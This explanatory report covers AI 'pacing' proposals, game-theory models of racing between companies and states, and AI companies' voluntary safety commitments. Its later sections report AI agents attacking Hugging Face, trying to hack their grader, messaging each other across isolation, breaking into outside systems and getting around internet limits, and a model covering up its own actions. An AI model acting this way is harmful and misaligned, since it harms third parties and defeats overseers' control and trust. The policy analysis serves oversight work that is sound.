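# Industry self-regulation combined with international AI regulation: feasibility and precedents

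## What is being proposed?

During 2026, several people who run leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies argued for combining self-regulation with multilateral regulation to slow AI down. Self-regulation means that companies set and enforce their own rules, individually or through an industry body, without being legally required to. Multilateral regulation means that three or more states agree on rules, with or without an international body to check compliance. An agreement between only two states is bilateral.

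The best-known version comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps: outside evaluators working permanently inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. He calls the aim "pacing", meaning deliberately slowing improvement in AI capabilities without stopping development.

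His proposal concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A company produces such a model in a training run, in which thousands of specialised processors called AI chips adjust the model's internal numbers for weeks or months until it performs well. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which a rule applies. Regulators like to base rules on compute because chips and data centres are physical, expensive and hard to hide in large numbers, whereas a better training method may leave no trace outside the company that has it.

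### Why slow down now?

As recently as January, Amodei thought a slowdown was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on while democracies held back. By June he had decided that transparency laws, chip export controls and better data on jobs were not enough, and he pointed to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos Preview. Two developments over the summer took him further, and he published the essay on 12 September (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA*).

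One was the speed of AI progress, which Amodei writes has increased drastically since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement. Models write code, run experiments and analyse results, and a better model does more of that work on the next one. Safety research does not speed up in the same way, the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网) explains in *Dario提全球AI限速三步计划！奥特曼马斯克第一时间支持* (2026), because researchers have to notice a new behaviour, work out its cause, design a safeguard and test it. If capabilities jump every few months, the safety team is always still fixing the previous model.

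The other was an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves) attacked outside targets without being told to, and tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was small. Amodei thinks that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked machines) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That forecast is his own judgement, and much of the plan's urgency depends on it.

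He thought the 2023 calls to pause AI made little sense, and he still does. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to any significant degree, so researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra months. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

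Even so, he does not want a pause, which is a halt to a defined kind of AI development for a set time or until a condition is met. Under pacing, training continues, but companies take enough time to align their models (make them behave as their developers intend) and put safeguards in place, and outsiders confirm that they have done so.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with ongoing, employee-like access to an AI company. Amodei gives METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as an example. The evaluators would have desks, badges, company laptops and roughly the same permissions as Anthropic's internal risk teams, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished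 model.

The publication rules matter as much as the badges. According to *AI進化太快恐失控！Anthropic倡減速 OpenAI為安全同意踩煞車*, an article on the Hong Kong news site HK01, evaluators may publish their views on risk, on incidents and on how much access they actually got, without Anthropic editing them. Anthropic may demand cuts for a few reasons, such as national security, legal privilege or trade secrets, but not because a finding is unfavorable. If a cut changes the conclusion, the evaluators may say so publicly.

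Anthropic committed to this step voluntarily and on its own, and Amodei asks governments to require the same of other frontier companies. He cites a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes sit among the staff. In The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, policy writer Aditya Sinha calls the comparison flattering, because bank examiners work for the supervisor, whereas Anthropic itself invites its evaluators, contracts with them and gives them badges. The objection is a good one, because a company can withdraw its invitation, a choice that a legal requirement would take away.

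### Coordination among democracies

Evaluators can confirm that one company is being careful, but that doesn't stop its competitors from moving faster. While the company holds back, rivals can release a better model and take its customers, investors and researchers. As a result, nobody wants to slow down first, even if everyone agrees that slowing down would be safer. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) gives this as the main reason for not relying on companies to slow down voluntarily.

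Amodei proposes that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. HK01 describes a system of checkpoints in which a model that reaches capability X must meet safety standards Y and Z before its developer goes further. For example, if a model can break out of most common sandboxes (the sealed-off computing environments in which companies test their systems), its developer would have to show that the model has almost no tendency to escape and seize other machines. Amodei also suggests limits on training compute, on training methods and on the speed at which companies use AI in their own research, 凤凰网 reports. According to Sinha's column, he concedes that companies might game these limits on inputs.

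Companies can write the standards voluntarily, and Amodei wants them to start at once because passing laws takes time. But to agree to slow down, they would need a government waiver from antitrust law, because competitors who jointly hold back products look like a cartel to competition lawyers. A government would also have to compel any company that declined to join. According to 凤凰网, Amodei hopes the US government will eventually extend the rules to every frontier developer.

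### Coordination with rival states

Agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's, are work for states. Companies can lend expertise and open their doors to inspectors, but they cannot sign a treaty. Amodei sets out four levels of ambition, which HK01 and 凤凰网 both describe:

1. A ban on using AI for plainly dangerous purposes, such as making biological weapons.
2. Common tests of frontier models before release, covering cyberattacks, biological risks and alignment.
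3. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei places just at the edge of what may be possible.
4. A large worldwide slowdown, perhaps with a pause in training, which he thinks very unlikely in the near term.

The higher levels raise the problem of verification, which means giving each party confidence that the others are keeping an agreement, chiefly by detecting violations. Amodei likens the speed limit to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their nuclear missiles without giving them up. Sinha replies that satellites can count missiles, but nobody watching a data centre from outside can tell whether its chips are training the next model or answering users' everyday questions. An agreement on speed would need a way to measure it, and in his view nobody has built one.

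Until such an agreement exists, Amodei argues, democracies should slow down by no more than the time they are ahead, according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). If they lose more time than that, Chinese projects could take the lead, which Amodei believes "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He therefore wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stop smuggling and remote use of foreign data centres, and prevent model theft and unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. According to The Indian Express, he argues that both sides will have more room to negotiate limits if the American lead grows over the next three to five years.

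Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind. On a simple reading, the lead is shorter than the slowdown. He also fears a dangerous swarm within six to twelve months, while the wider lead that is supposed to make a deal easier would take years to build. For the period he is most worried about, the plan therefore depends on what companies and governments in democracies do by themselves.

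ChinaTalk offers a way around the first difficulty. Chinese companies progress faster by learning from American companies' released models, proven methods and leaked ideas. Without that help, they would be about 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to learn from, so the United States could perhaps regulate its own industry and stay ahead without an agreement. That would weaken one argument for a deal with China, but it would not remove the risk that a Chinese model built without comparable safeguards causes the damage.

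Widening the lead may also make a deal harder to reach. Bauschard warns that Beijing could see an overwhelming American advantage as a threat to its chance to act, and be tempted to act before that chance is gone. The policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, doubts that a government will negotiate after hearing itself described as a grave danger, and would rather start from what both sides stand to lose. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that, in early reactions, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei, but President Trump refused a slowdown and China's Global Times attacked the plan as a bid for American hegemony.

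Amodei's June essay had instead emphasized a coalition of democracies that would share supply chains and deny adversaries access to them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argued in response that countries with no part in writing the rules of such a system are unlikely to cooperate with it. Rules among democracies would count as multilateral regulation, but they would leave out the rival whose behaviour worries Amodei most.

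### The employees' letter

Employees of the leading AI companies used the phrase "pacing the frontier" before Amodei did, as the name of an open letter they published in late July 2026. They wrote that automated AI research might push capabilities beyond human understanding or control, that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

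The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, stresses that the signatories wanted preparation and did not ask for a slowdown now. People who disagreed about whether it was time to slow down could therefore sign the same text, and 1,224 people had signed when he wrote. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. He reproduces a count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's had signed. These figures are a poor guide to what ordinary employees think, but the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who are well placed to see how fast the work is going.

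Such wide agreement required vague wording. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, complained that readers could take "emerging risks" to mean anything from models that break into other companies' systems to the replacement of humanity. Thezvi agrees that the ambiguity is deliberate and thinks it was worth it. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Fist and Khan identify three claims in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that having the option to slow down is a good way to handle those risks. They are uncertain about how events will go but favour preparing now, with policies that would have few downsides if the fears prove overblown.

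### From pledges to law

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned part of the plan into an outline for legislation with five principles. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic had invited in September. The law would also cap the speed of recursive self-improvement, so that the process never runs entirely by itself, and pace frontier development more generally. Amodei wants any federal law to work mainly as a floor, leaving American states free to go further in most areas, and he does not want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits over harm. "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", he writes, in a passage that thezvi quotes with approval.

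Voluntary action by companies still has a role in this proposal, which Amodei calls the "race to the top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After hearing this from a few recruits, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Thezvi accepts that this happens, but notes that Anthropic has to stay near the front of the AI race to have such influence, and so speeds up the race it wants to make safer.

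He also doubts that the legal duties would have much effect. A company could satisfy the letter of a risk-report rule while disclosing little, and he accuses Anthropic itself of writing one safety framework to comply with California's AI law, SB 53, and keeping a separate one that it actually intends to follow. He adds that the companies have already given evaluators less access than they promised.

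Amodei rejects a pause more firmly in the November essay than in the first, now calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that AI can be built safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he says, it would stop. Thezvi asks whether he would want a pause that bound every relevant party. If rivals are the obstacle, an agreement that states could verify would remove it. But if Amodei would refuse even a universal pause, better verification would not lead him to support anything beyond pacing.

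In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to slow everyone down. Even if Amodei is sincere, a checkpoint that a rich company can pass and a newcomer cannot will protect the rich company.

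### Why join the two?

Companies have the access and expertise to know what is happening in a training run, while states see little of what happens inside companies. But states can bind companies and one another, which companies cannot do to their foreign rivals.

Whether combining industry self-regulation with international regulation would work depends on whether the parties want to comply, whether cheating would be detected, and whether detection would have consequences. A company that slows down may lose customers, and a state may fear for its security. An evaluator working at Anthropic learns nothing about a data centre in another country, and a satellite photograph of that data centre shows the building but not what its computers are doing. Evaluators can publish any violations they find, but stopping a training run requires the company's consent or a government order, and no court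 can give that order to a rival state.

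## When is restraint rational for a company or a state that has rivals?

Companies within a country have an incentive to race each other, and so do states. In both cases, whoever slows down alone loses ground to rivals, while everyone shares the added safety.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three competing companies during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its compute to use for making models more capable. Using more brings its profits forward and improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. It also raises the chance of a catastrophe that would ruin all three, but each company counts only its own share of that harm.

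Gan, an economist, asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a company will accept it. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.25% is enough. A company in a race requires 8.3%, and 7.5 points of that are due to the contest for the prize. In Gan's model, three racing companies get through the period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule extends the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to 6%. If the rule can add only 12 months, which is closer to the year or two that Amodei hopes for, the chance is 47%.

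These percentages are not forecasts, and the model's logic is more useful than its numbers. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of commercial competition so that the companies in his model would race at that speed. In the model, companies would break a voluntary pledge to keep to the common pace, because each would gain by speeding up. Requiring every company to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5% would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 54%, but the companies would still be tempted to speed up and would race harder. Adding a common pace to this requirement would lower the chance to about 4%.

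Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful than Gan about companies left to themselves. In Gan's model each company picks one speed for the whole period, whereas in theirs two companies watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily, and if either company's models get ahead of it, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Of racing and pacing, only racing is stable when the danger is low, only pacing is stable when it is high, and either can happen in between. Pacing is harder to sustain if companies can hide their newest models for a while, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Embedded evaluators might therefore help companies trust each other as well as reassure the public.

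If American companies agreed to slow down and their government enforced the deal, the government would then have to worry about China. Gan (2026) argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that domestic coordination leaves a country exposed to a foreign rival that has not slowed down. If Chinese developers kept racing, American companies would ask for looser rules, and their government would have a reason to agree.

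A company's violation can also undermine an agreement between states. If the United States and China agreed on a limit and one American company secretly trained past it, China could not easily tell whether the company had deceived the US government or had its approval. China might start racing again, and the American companies that had kept to the limit would then face a foreign rival as well as the domestic one that had broken it. Even a measure that reduces competition between companies can worsen competition between states. Gan finds that companies would slow to the common pace if they all published their capability research simultaneously, since none could get ahead. But foreign rivals could read that research too.

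### A worked example

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose in every period whether to hold back or race. They can be companies or states. The table gives their payoffs, with A's first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single period, racing is better for each side whatever the other does. It brings 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. So both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

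Repeating the game can change whether restraint is rational. Suppose that once either side is caught cheating, both race from then on. How much this threat matters depends on the discount factor, d, the value today of one unit received next period. A patient player has a d close to 1.

Cheating brings 2 extra now, because the cheat gets 5 instead of 3. Getting caught costs 2 in every later period, because the cheat then gets 1 instead of 3. Those later losses are worth 2(d + d² + d³ + …) today, which equals 2d/(1 − d). If the rival detects the cheat with probability p, cheating stops paying when

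p × 2d/(1 − d) ≥ 2, which means p ≥ (1 − d)/d.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the later losses add up to 18, so a detection probability of 1/9 is enough to deter cheating. With a discount factor of 0.6, they add up to 3, and the probability has to be 2/3. Below 0.5, even certain detection does not deter cheating. The threshold is the same for someone who plans to cheat repeatedly, because a cheat who escapes detection faces the same choice again next period.

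Patient rivals can keep an agreement even when monitoring is quite poor. A company that needs to impress investors this year, or a government that expects to lose office, may have to be monitored much more closely.

Gan gets a similar result for two states with different payoffs, finding that a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter a calculating government from a secret advance. But at that level 68% of attempts would succeed, so the monitoring may do little to protect against a reckless government that tries anyway.

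### When one cheat can win everything

The example assumes that the two sides carry on as before after one of them cheats undetected. Many people expect AI to be different. A Lawfare essay reports that participants in the race between the United States and China believe the winner could gain unassailable military dominance, although the essay calls the race misguided.

With a discount factor of 0.9, permanent cooperation is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, and permanent racing is worth 10. Now suppose that one undetected period of racing yields a decisive, irreversible lead, worth W from the next period onwards. Cheating is then worth

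5 + 0.9 × [10p + (1 − p)W],

against 30 for holding back. If W is exactly 30, the lead is worth no more than a return to cooperation, and 1/9 is still enough. If W is more than 30, a detection probability of 1/9 no longer deters. A prize worth 60 requires 64%, and one worth 300 requires 94%. The larger the prize, the closer detection has to come to certainty.

Cheating also has to be detected before the cheat's lead becomes decisive, because after that the other side can no longer punish it by racing. Verification can therefore make an agreement more stable even though it cannot stop anyone from leaving. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that verification makes a large lead harder to build, and so lowers the expected value of defecting, as long as nobody has compromised the verification. Gan's model of how long a pause can hold centers on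 how much time a state has to respond.

### When both sides would rather hold back

The payoffs so far make racing alone the best outcome for either side, but someone who expects very capable AI to escape human control would rank it lower. Suppose that racing alone brings only 2, because the racer may destroy itself along with its rival. Each side then prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race only if it expects the other to race. This is an assurance game, also known as a trust dilemma. Mutual restraint is stable without any punishment, but so is mutual racing, because neither side wants to be the only one holding back.

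Each side must then estimate the probability, q, that the other will hold back. The average payoff is 3q for holding back and 2q + (1 − q) for racing, so holding back is better when q is above 1/2. Inspectors are still needed, but their job is easier because they only have to reassure each side that the other is holding back.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that in a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, each state does better by holding back if its rival does too. It values mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 2, mutual racing at 1 and holding back alone at 0. With those payoffs, holding back is the better choice for a state that sees more than a 1/9 chance that its rival will do the same. The paper concludes that verification can be far from perfect and that states would have little need for strong enforcement.

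Their case starts from the same belief that undermined the repeated game, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, they reason, a rival might attack data centres before the project was finished. Capabilities would probably have to improve extremely fast to produce such an advantage, leaving little time to work out how to control the system. Whoever did control it could overpower their own country's institutions as well as foreign armies.

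I find the first half of this argument more convincing than the conclusion about enforcement, 

because a state may fear its rival more than the technology. Katzke and Futerman give an example themselves. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence that it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. If it regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control, it will build. Evidence that brought the 20% below 10% would reverse the decision.

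Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that military relations with potential enemies are not "pure conflict and opposition" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2019). *The Future of Arms Control* lists the aims that enemies can share: making war less likely, limiting it if it comes, and reducing the costs and risks of preparing for it.

Some models of AI competition exclude any interest that rivals share. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Under this definition, pausing alone always makes a state less secure, so rivals race. But the formula leaves out disasters that harm both sides, which are what supporters of restraint worry about.

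Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, include both concerns. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and vary how bad states think it would be, how much the winner gains and how far ahead the leader is. Four games result:

| Game | What the states believe | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | A catastrophe would be so bad that racing is not worth it | Both pause |
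| Trust | A shared pause beats a shared race, but pausing alone is dangerous | Both pause or both race |
| Subversion | The leader fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway; the follower fears it less and sees a small chance to overtake | The leader pauses and the follower races |
| Preemption | A rival's victory is a greater danger than a catastrophe | Both race |

Racing is most tempting when the two sides are nearly level. This partly supports Amodei's wish for a wider American lead, but a wider lead may only turn Preemption into Subversion, unless China fears a catastrophe too. Monitoring has to provide reassurance in Trust, while in Preemption it has to keep any secret lead small, as *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) recommends, and make cheating unattractive.

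Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe, argue that fear of losing control of AI is growing. They cite open letters by researchers, as well as polls, including one in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Letters and polls are weak evidence of what leaders in Washington and Beijing believe, and those leaders' beliefs determine which game the two states are playing.

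### Why an industry regulates itself

Companies have reasons for restraint that states lack, because governments can pass laws that bind companies. One reason is to prevent such laws. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) starts from the fact that consumers must spend time and money to campaign for a law. If an industry improves enough by itself, the campaign is no longer worth the trouble. In the paper's data, companies cut releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation rose, as measured by membership in conservation groups.

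Companies that regulate themselves to forestall a law can be expected to adopt rules just strict enough to weaken the campaign for it, and usually looser than the law would have been. They can also be expected to loosen those rules when the threat of a law fades. President Trump opposes a slowdown, so AI companies have little federal law to forestall, and this motive gives them little reason to accept a costly limit.

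Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, adds that governments may use voluntary agreements, which are weak tools, when political opposition blocks stronger ones. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, fits this fairly well. The companies accepted safety controls and audits, but Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

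A second motive is to protect a shared reputation. After a serious accident at one AI company, customers and politicians may distrust all of them. Innes and Sam (2008) mention boycotts and legal liability among the things companies try to avoid through voluntary environmental measures. An industry with this motive should be strict about failures the public would notice and blame on the whole industry, such as agents attacking outside computers. It has less reason to be strict about dangers that stay inside the companies, including the speed of automated research.

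Companies may also want to bind their competitors. A company that wants to slow down needs the others to do the same, so it should favour strict rules, outside checks and a law that covers companies that refuse to join. But a company that wants to burden its rivals should favour strict rules too. Innes and Sam list this as a possible motive, and Karpf suspects it when he warns about checkpoints that only rich companies can pass. A better test of a company's motive than the strictness of a rule is whether the rule would also burden the company itself. A speed limit that delayed Anthropic's next model would burden it far more than a checkpoint it already passes.

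### Can a leader slow down alone?

The usual objection to acting first is that it only gives rivals the lead. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that Roussel and colleagues quote, warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

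Restraint can be rational for a company or state that is far enough ahead of its rivals to give up part of its lead. *America First*, a Substack post, points out that the need for global coordination depends on the premise that China might otherwise overtake the United States.

The margin may also last longer than it looks. In Gan's model, a follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. When the leader stops, the follower slows down as it runs out of things to learn. If the follower gains u times as much from the leader as from its own research, a halted leader stays ahead for (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u times its original lead. With u = 4, this multiplier is about 2, so a six-month lead lasts about 12 months, compared with only six if the follower learns almost nothing from the leader.

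Nobody has measured u directly. Gan calculates from the six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time in the AI Futures Project's scenario that learning equals about 80% of the follower's initial progress. ChinaTalk's figures on how much Chinese developers gain from American work point in the same direction, but are also estimates.

A leader can slow down without being overtaken if it keeps advancing at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. However, its lead still shrinks, which leaves less time for a later halt.

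How much a pause by the leading country reduces the risk depends on whether the follower can still cause a catastrophe after the leader finishes. In Gan's model, if the first country to finish can end the danger everywhere, for example by defending against the other's AI, a 12-month pause by the leader alone cuts the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, and a mutual pause of the same length cuts it to 27%. Without that assumption, even a mutual pause of 24 months leaves the chance at 79%, because the follower later completes its own, less careful project.

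Some domestic rules can make the world less safe. Gan finds that a monthly ceiling on risk makes the leader's own models less likely to cause a catastrophe but raises the worldwide chance of one. The ceiling slows the leader most near the end, when models are most dangerous, and gives a rival with weaker safety practices time to catch up.

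## What have AI companies' voluntary commitments delivered?

AI companies have made public promises about safety since 2023. They have a fair record of keeping promises to test models and publish the results, and a worse one on promises to slow down or stop. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew the best-known promise to stop.

### Promises made in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Among other things, they promised to have people inside and outside the company test their models for dangers before release, share what they learned about risks with governments and one another, report publicly on what their models could do, and protect their model weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them has a copy of the model. Nine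 more companies had signed by the summer of 2024.

Sanger (2026) recalls in an analysis published by Business Standard that AI companies agreed to monitor themselves because federal rules could not keep up with new models. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the companies' pledges, told Sanger that the White House knew in 2023 that they would not be enough. President Biden therefore issued an executive order that created a small government institute to set standards and test models before release. President Trump later overrode the order, and the institute, since renamed, now has only a minor role.

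*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) used a detailed rubric to score the 16 companies on the eight commitments, based on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

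The researchers counted only public evidence, so a company could have had excellent security and still scored zero if it published nothing about it. But competitors and foreign governments have to judge from the same evidence, and a promise they cannot check gives them little reason to hold back in return.

In May 2024, 16 companies made more demanding promises at a summit in Seoul. Each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable. If a company could not keep the risks below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model. The signatories included China's Zhipu AI and companies from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. By the end of 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published frontier safety policies, none of them Chinese. Each company chose its own thresholds, and the signatories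 appointed nobody to decide whether a model had crossed one.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also signed safety commitments, drafted by the AI Industry Alliance of China, an industry body with close ties to the government. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangers, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent, and study the risks of frontier AI. The alliance presented an expanded version at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. These commitments resemble those made to the White House more than those made in Seoul, because they include no promise to stop if a model becomes too dangerous. Chinese developers have published less than American ones about their tests for extreme risks, so it is hard to tell how well they have kept their promises.

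In 2025 the European Union introduced a code of practice, something between a pledge and a law, that companies could choose to sign. In *The Week in AI Governance*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (called thezvi in earlier sections) writes that the code's safety chapter strengthened the companies' earlier commitments and added a way to enforce them, so that even Anthropic would have to do more. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to sign the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it.

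Meta's refusal illustrates a problem that Just Security raises about a June 2026 executive order, which lets American developers submit models for government review before release. A voluntary regime covers only the companies that choose to cooperate, and they can stop at any time.

### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became dangerous before adequate safeguards were ready. In February 2026 the company replaced the policy with a third version that dropped the promise. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

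Anthropic attributed its decision to competition. It argued that if a careful developer paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic had done more than any other company to present itself as an exception, but its argument was the same as the one for racing in a prisoner's dilemma.

The old promise had a weakness, because it committed Anthropic to stopping regardless of what its competitors did. But the new condition does little to change their behaviour. A promise to hold back if rivals did the same would give them a reason to slow down, but Anthropic will now hold back only when it is far ahead, which gives them none.

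Anthropic has replaced the promise with published plans for its safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models, which outsiders have been able to criticise in public. In the first report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development. It gave METR unpublished material to examine as well. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, which leaves open whether the risk was in fact low. Under the old policy, failing to show that a model was safe enough was supposed to stop the work, whereas now it leads to a critical review.

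The policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the change among the decisions he thinks are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's image, along with contracts for $500 billion of compute and heavy spending on automated AI research. Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had required sacrifices from the company. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reports that this list included delaying the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, filtering out dangerous biology very aggressively, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and supporting California's AI law. Mowshowitz accepts that the sacrifices were substantial, but suspects that other considerations forced several of the decisions.

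### The incidents and pauses of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. In August, METR's investigators reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible.

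Anthropic has also reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test, and Meta has disclosed a similar incident (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Sanger notes that companies discovered nearly all such cases after the fact. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, a claim no court has yet tested (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

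The companies did respond by holding back some of their work:

| Company | What it held back | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two weeks of the training that prepares its latest models for release, announced on 18 August; its largest planned training run of this type waited until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests, and for several weeks its riskier training environments (simulated tasks on which models practise), announced on 31 August | Break-ins by Claude models |
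| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, until it had more safeguards, announced by 25 September | An agent in training got around limits on its internet access |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October | Poor results in internal tests |

OpenAI described the first of these pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's September pause, although the Associated Press linked it to summer incidents in which agents probed US government websites. Accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra also differ. Sanger writes that OpenAI ended work on the model after it showed high levels of what the company calls deception, including covering up its own actions. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI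 shelved the public release because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks.

These decisions are evidence for self-regulation. No law forced OpenAI to give up a model it was about to sell, and it did so while looking for new investors. GPT-6.1 Astra is the most encouraging case because OpenAI found the fault in its own tests and acted before the public could use the model. Anthropic's delay of Mythos also came before the summer's incidents.

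The training pauses are weaker evidence. Each followed an embarrassing failure, and the company decided for itself what to pause, when to pause it and when to resume. The pauses were also short. The August one lasted two weeks, whereas Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. Earlier warnings did not have the same effect as a public failure. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times revealed that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

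The pauses are consistent with companies wanting to protect a shared reputation, since the companies stopped work when agents broke into other people's computers or ignored their limits. None of the pauses in the table was a response to the speed of automated AI research, which is the danger Amodei's speed limit is meant to address.

OpenAI shows signs of a more lasting change in how it spends its time. It reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that the working weeks it recorded for safety and alignment research rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. The growth accelerated after the Hugging Face attack. These are the company's own figures, and more safety research does not by itself slow AI development.

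### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

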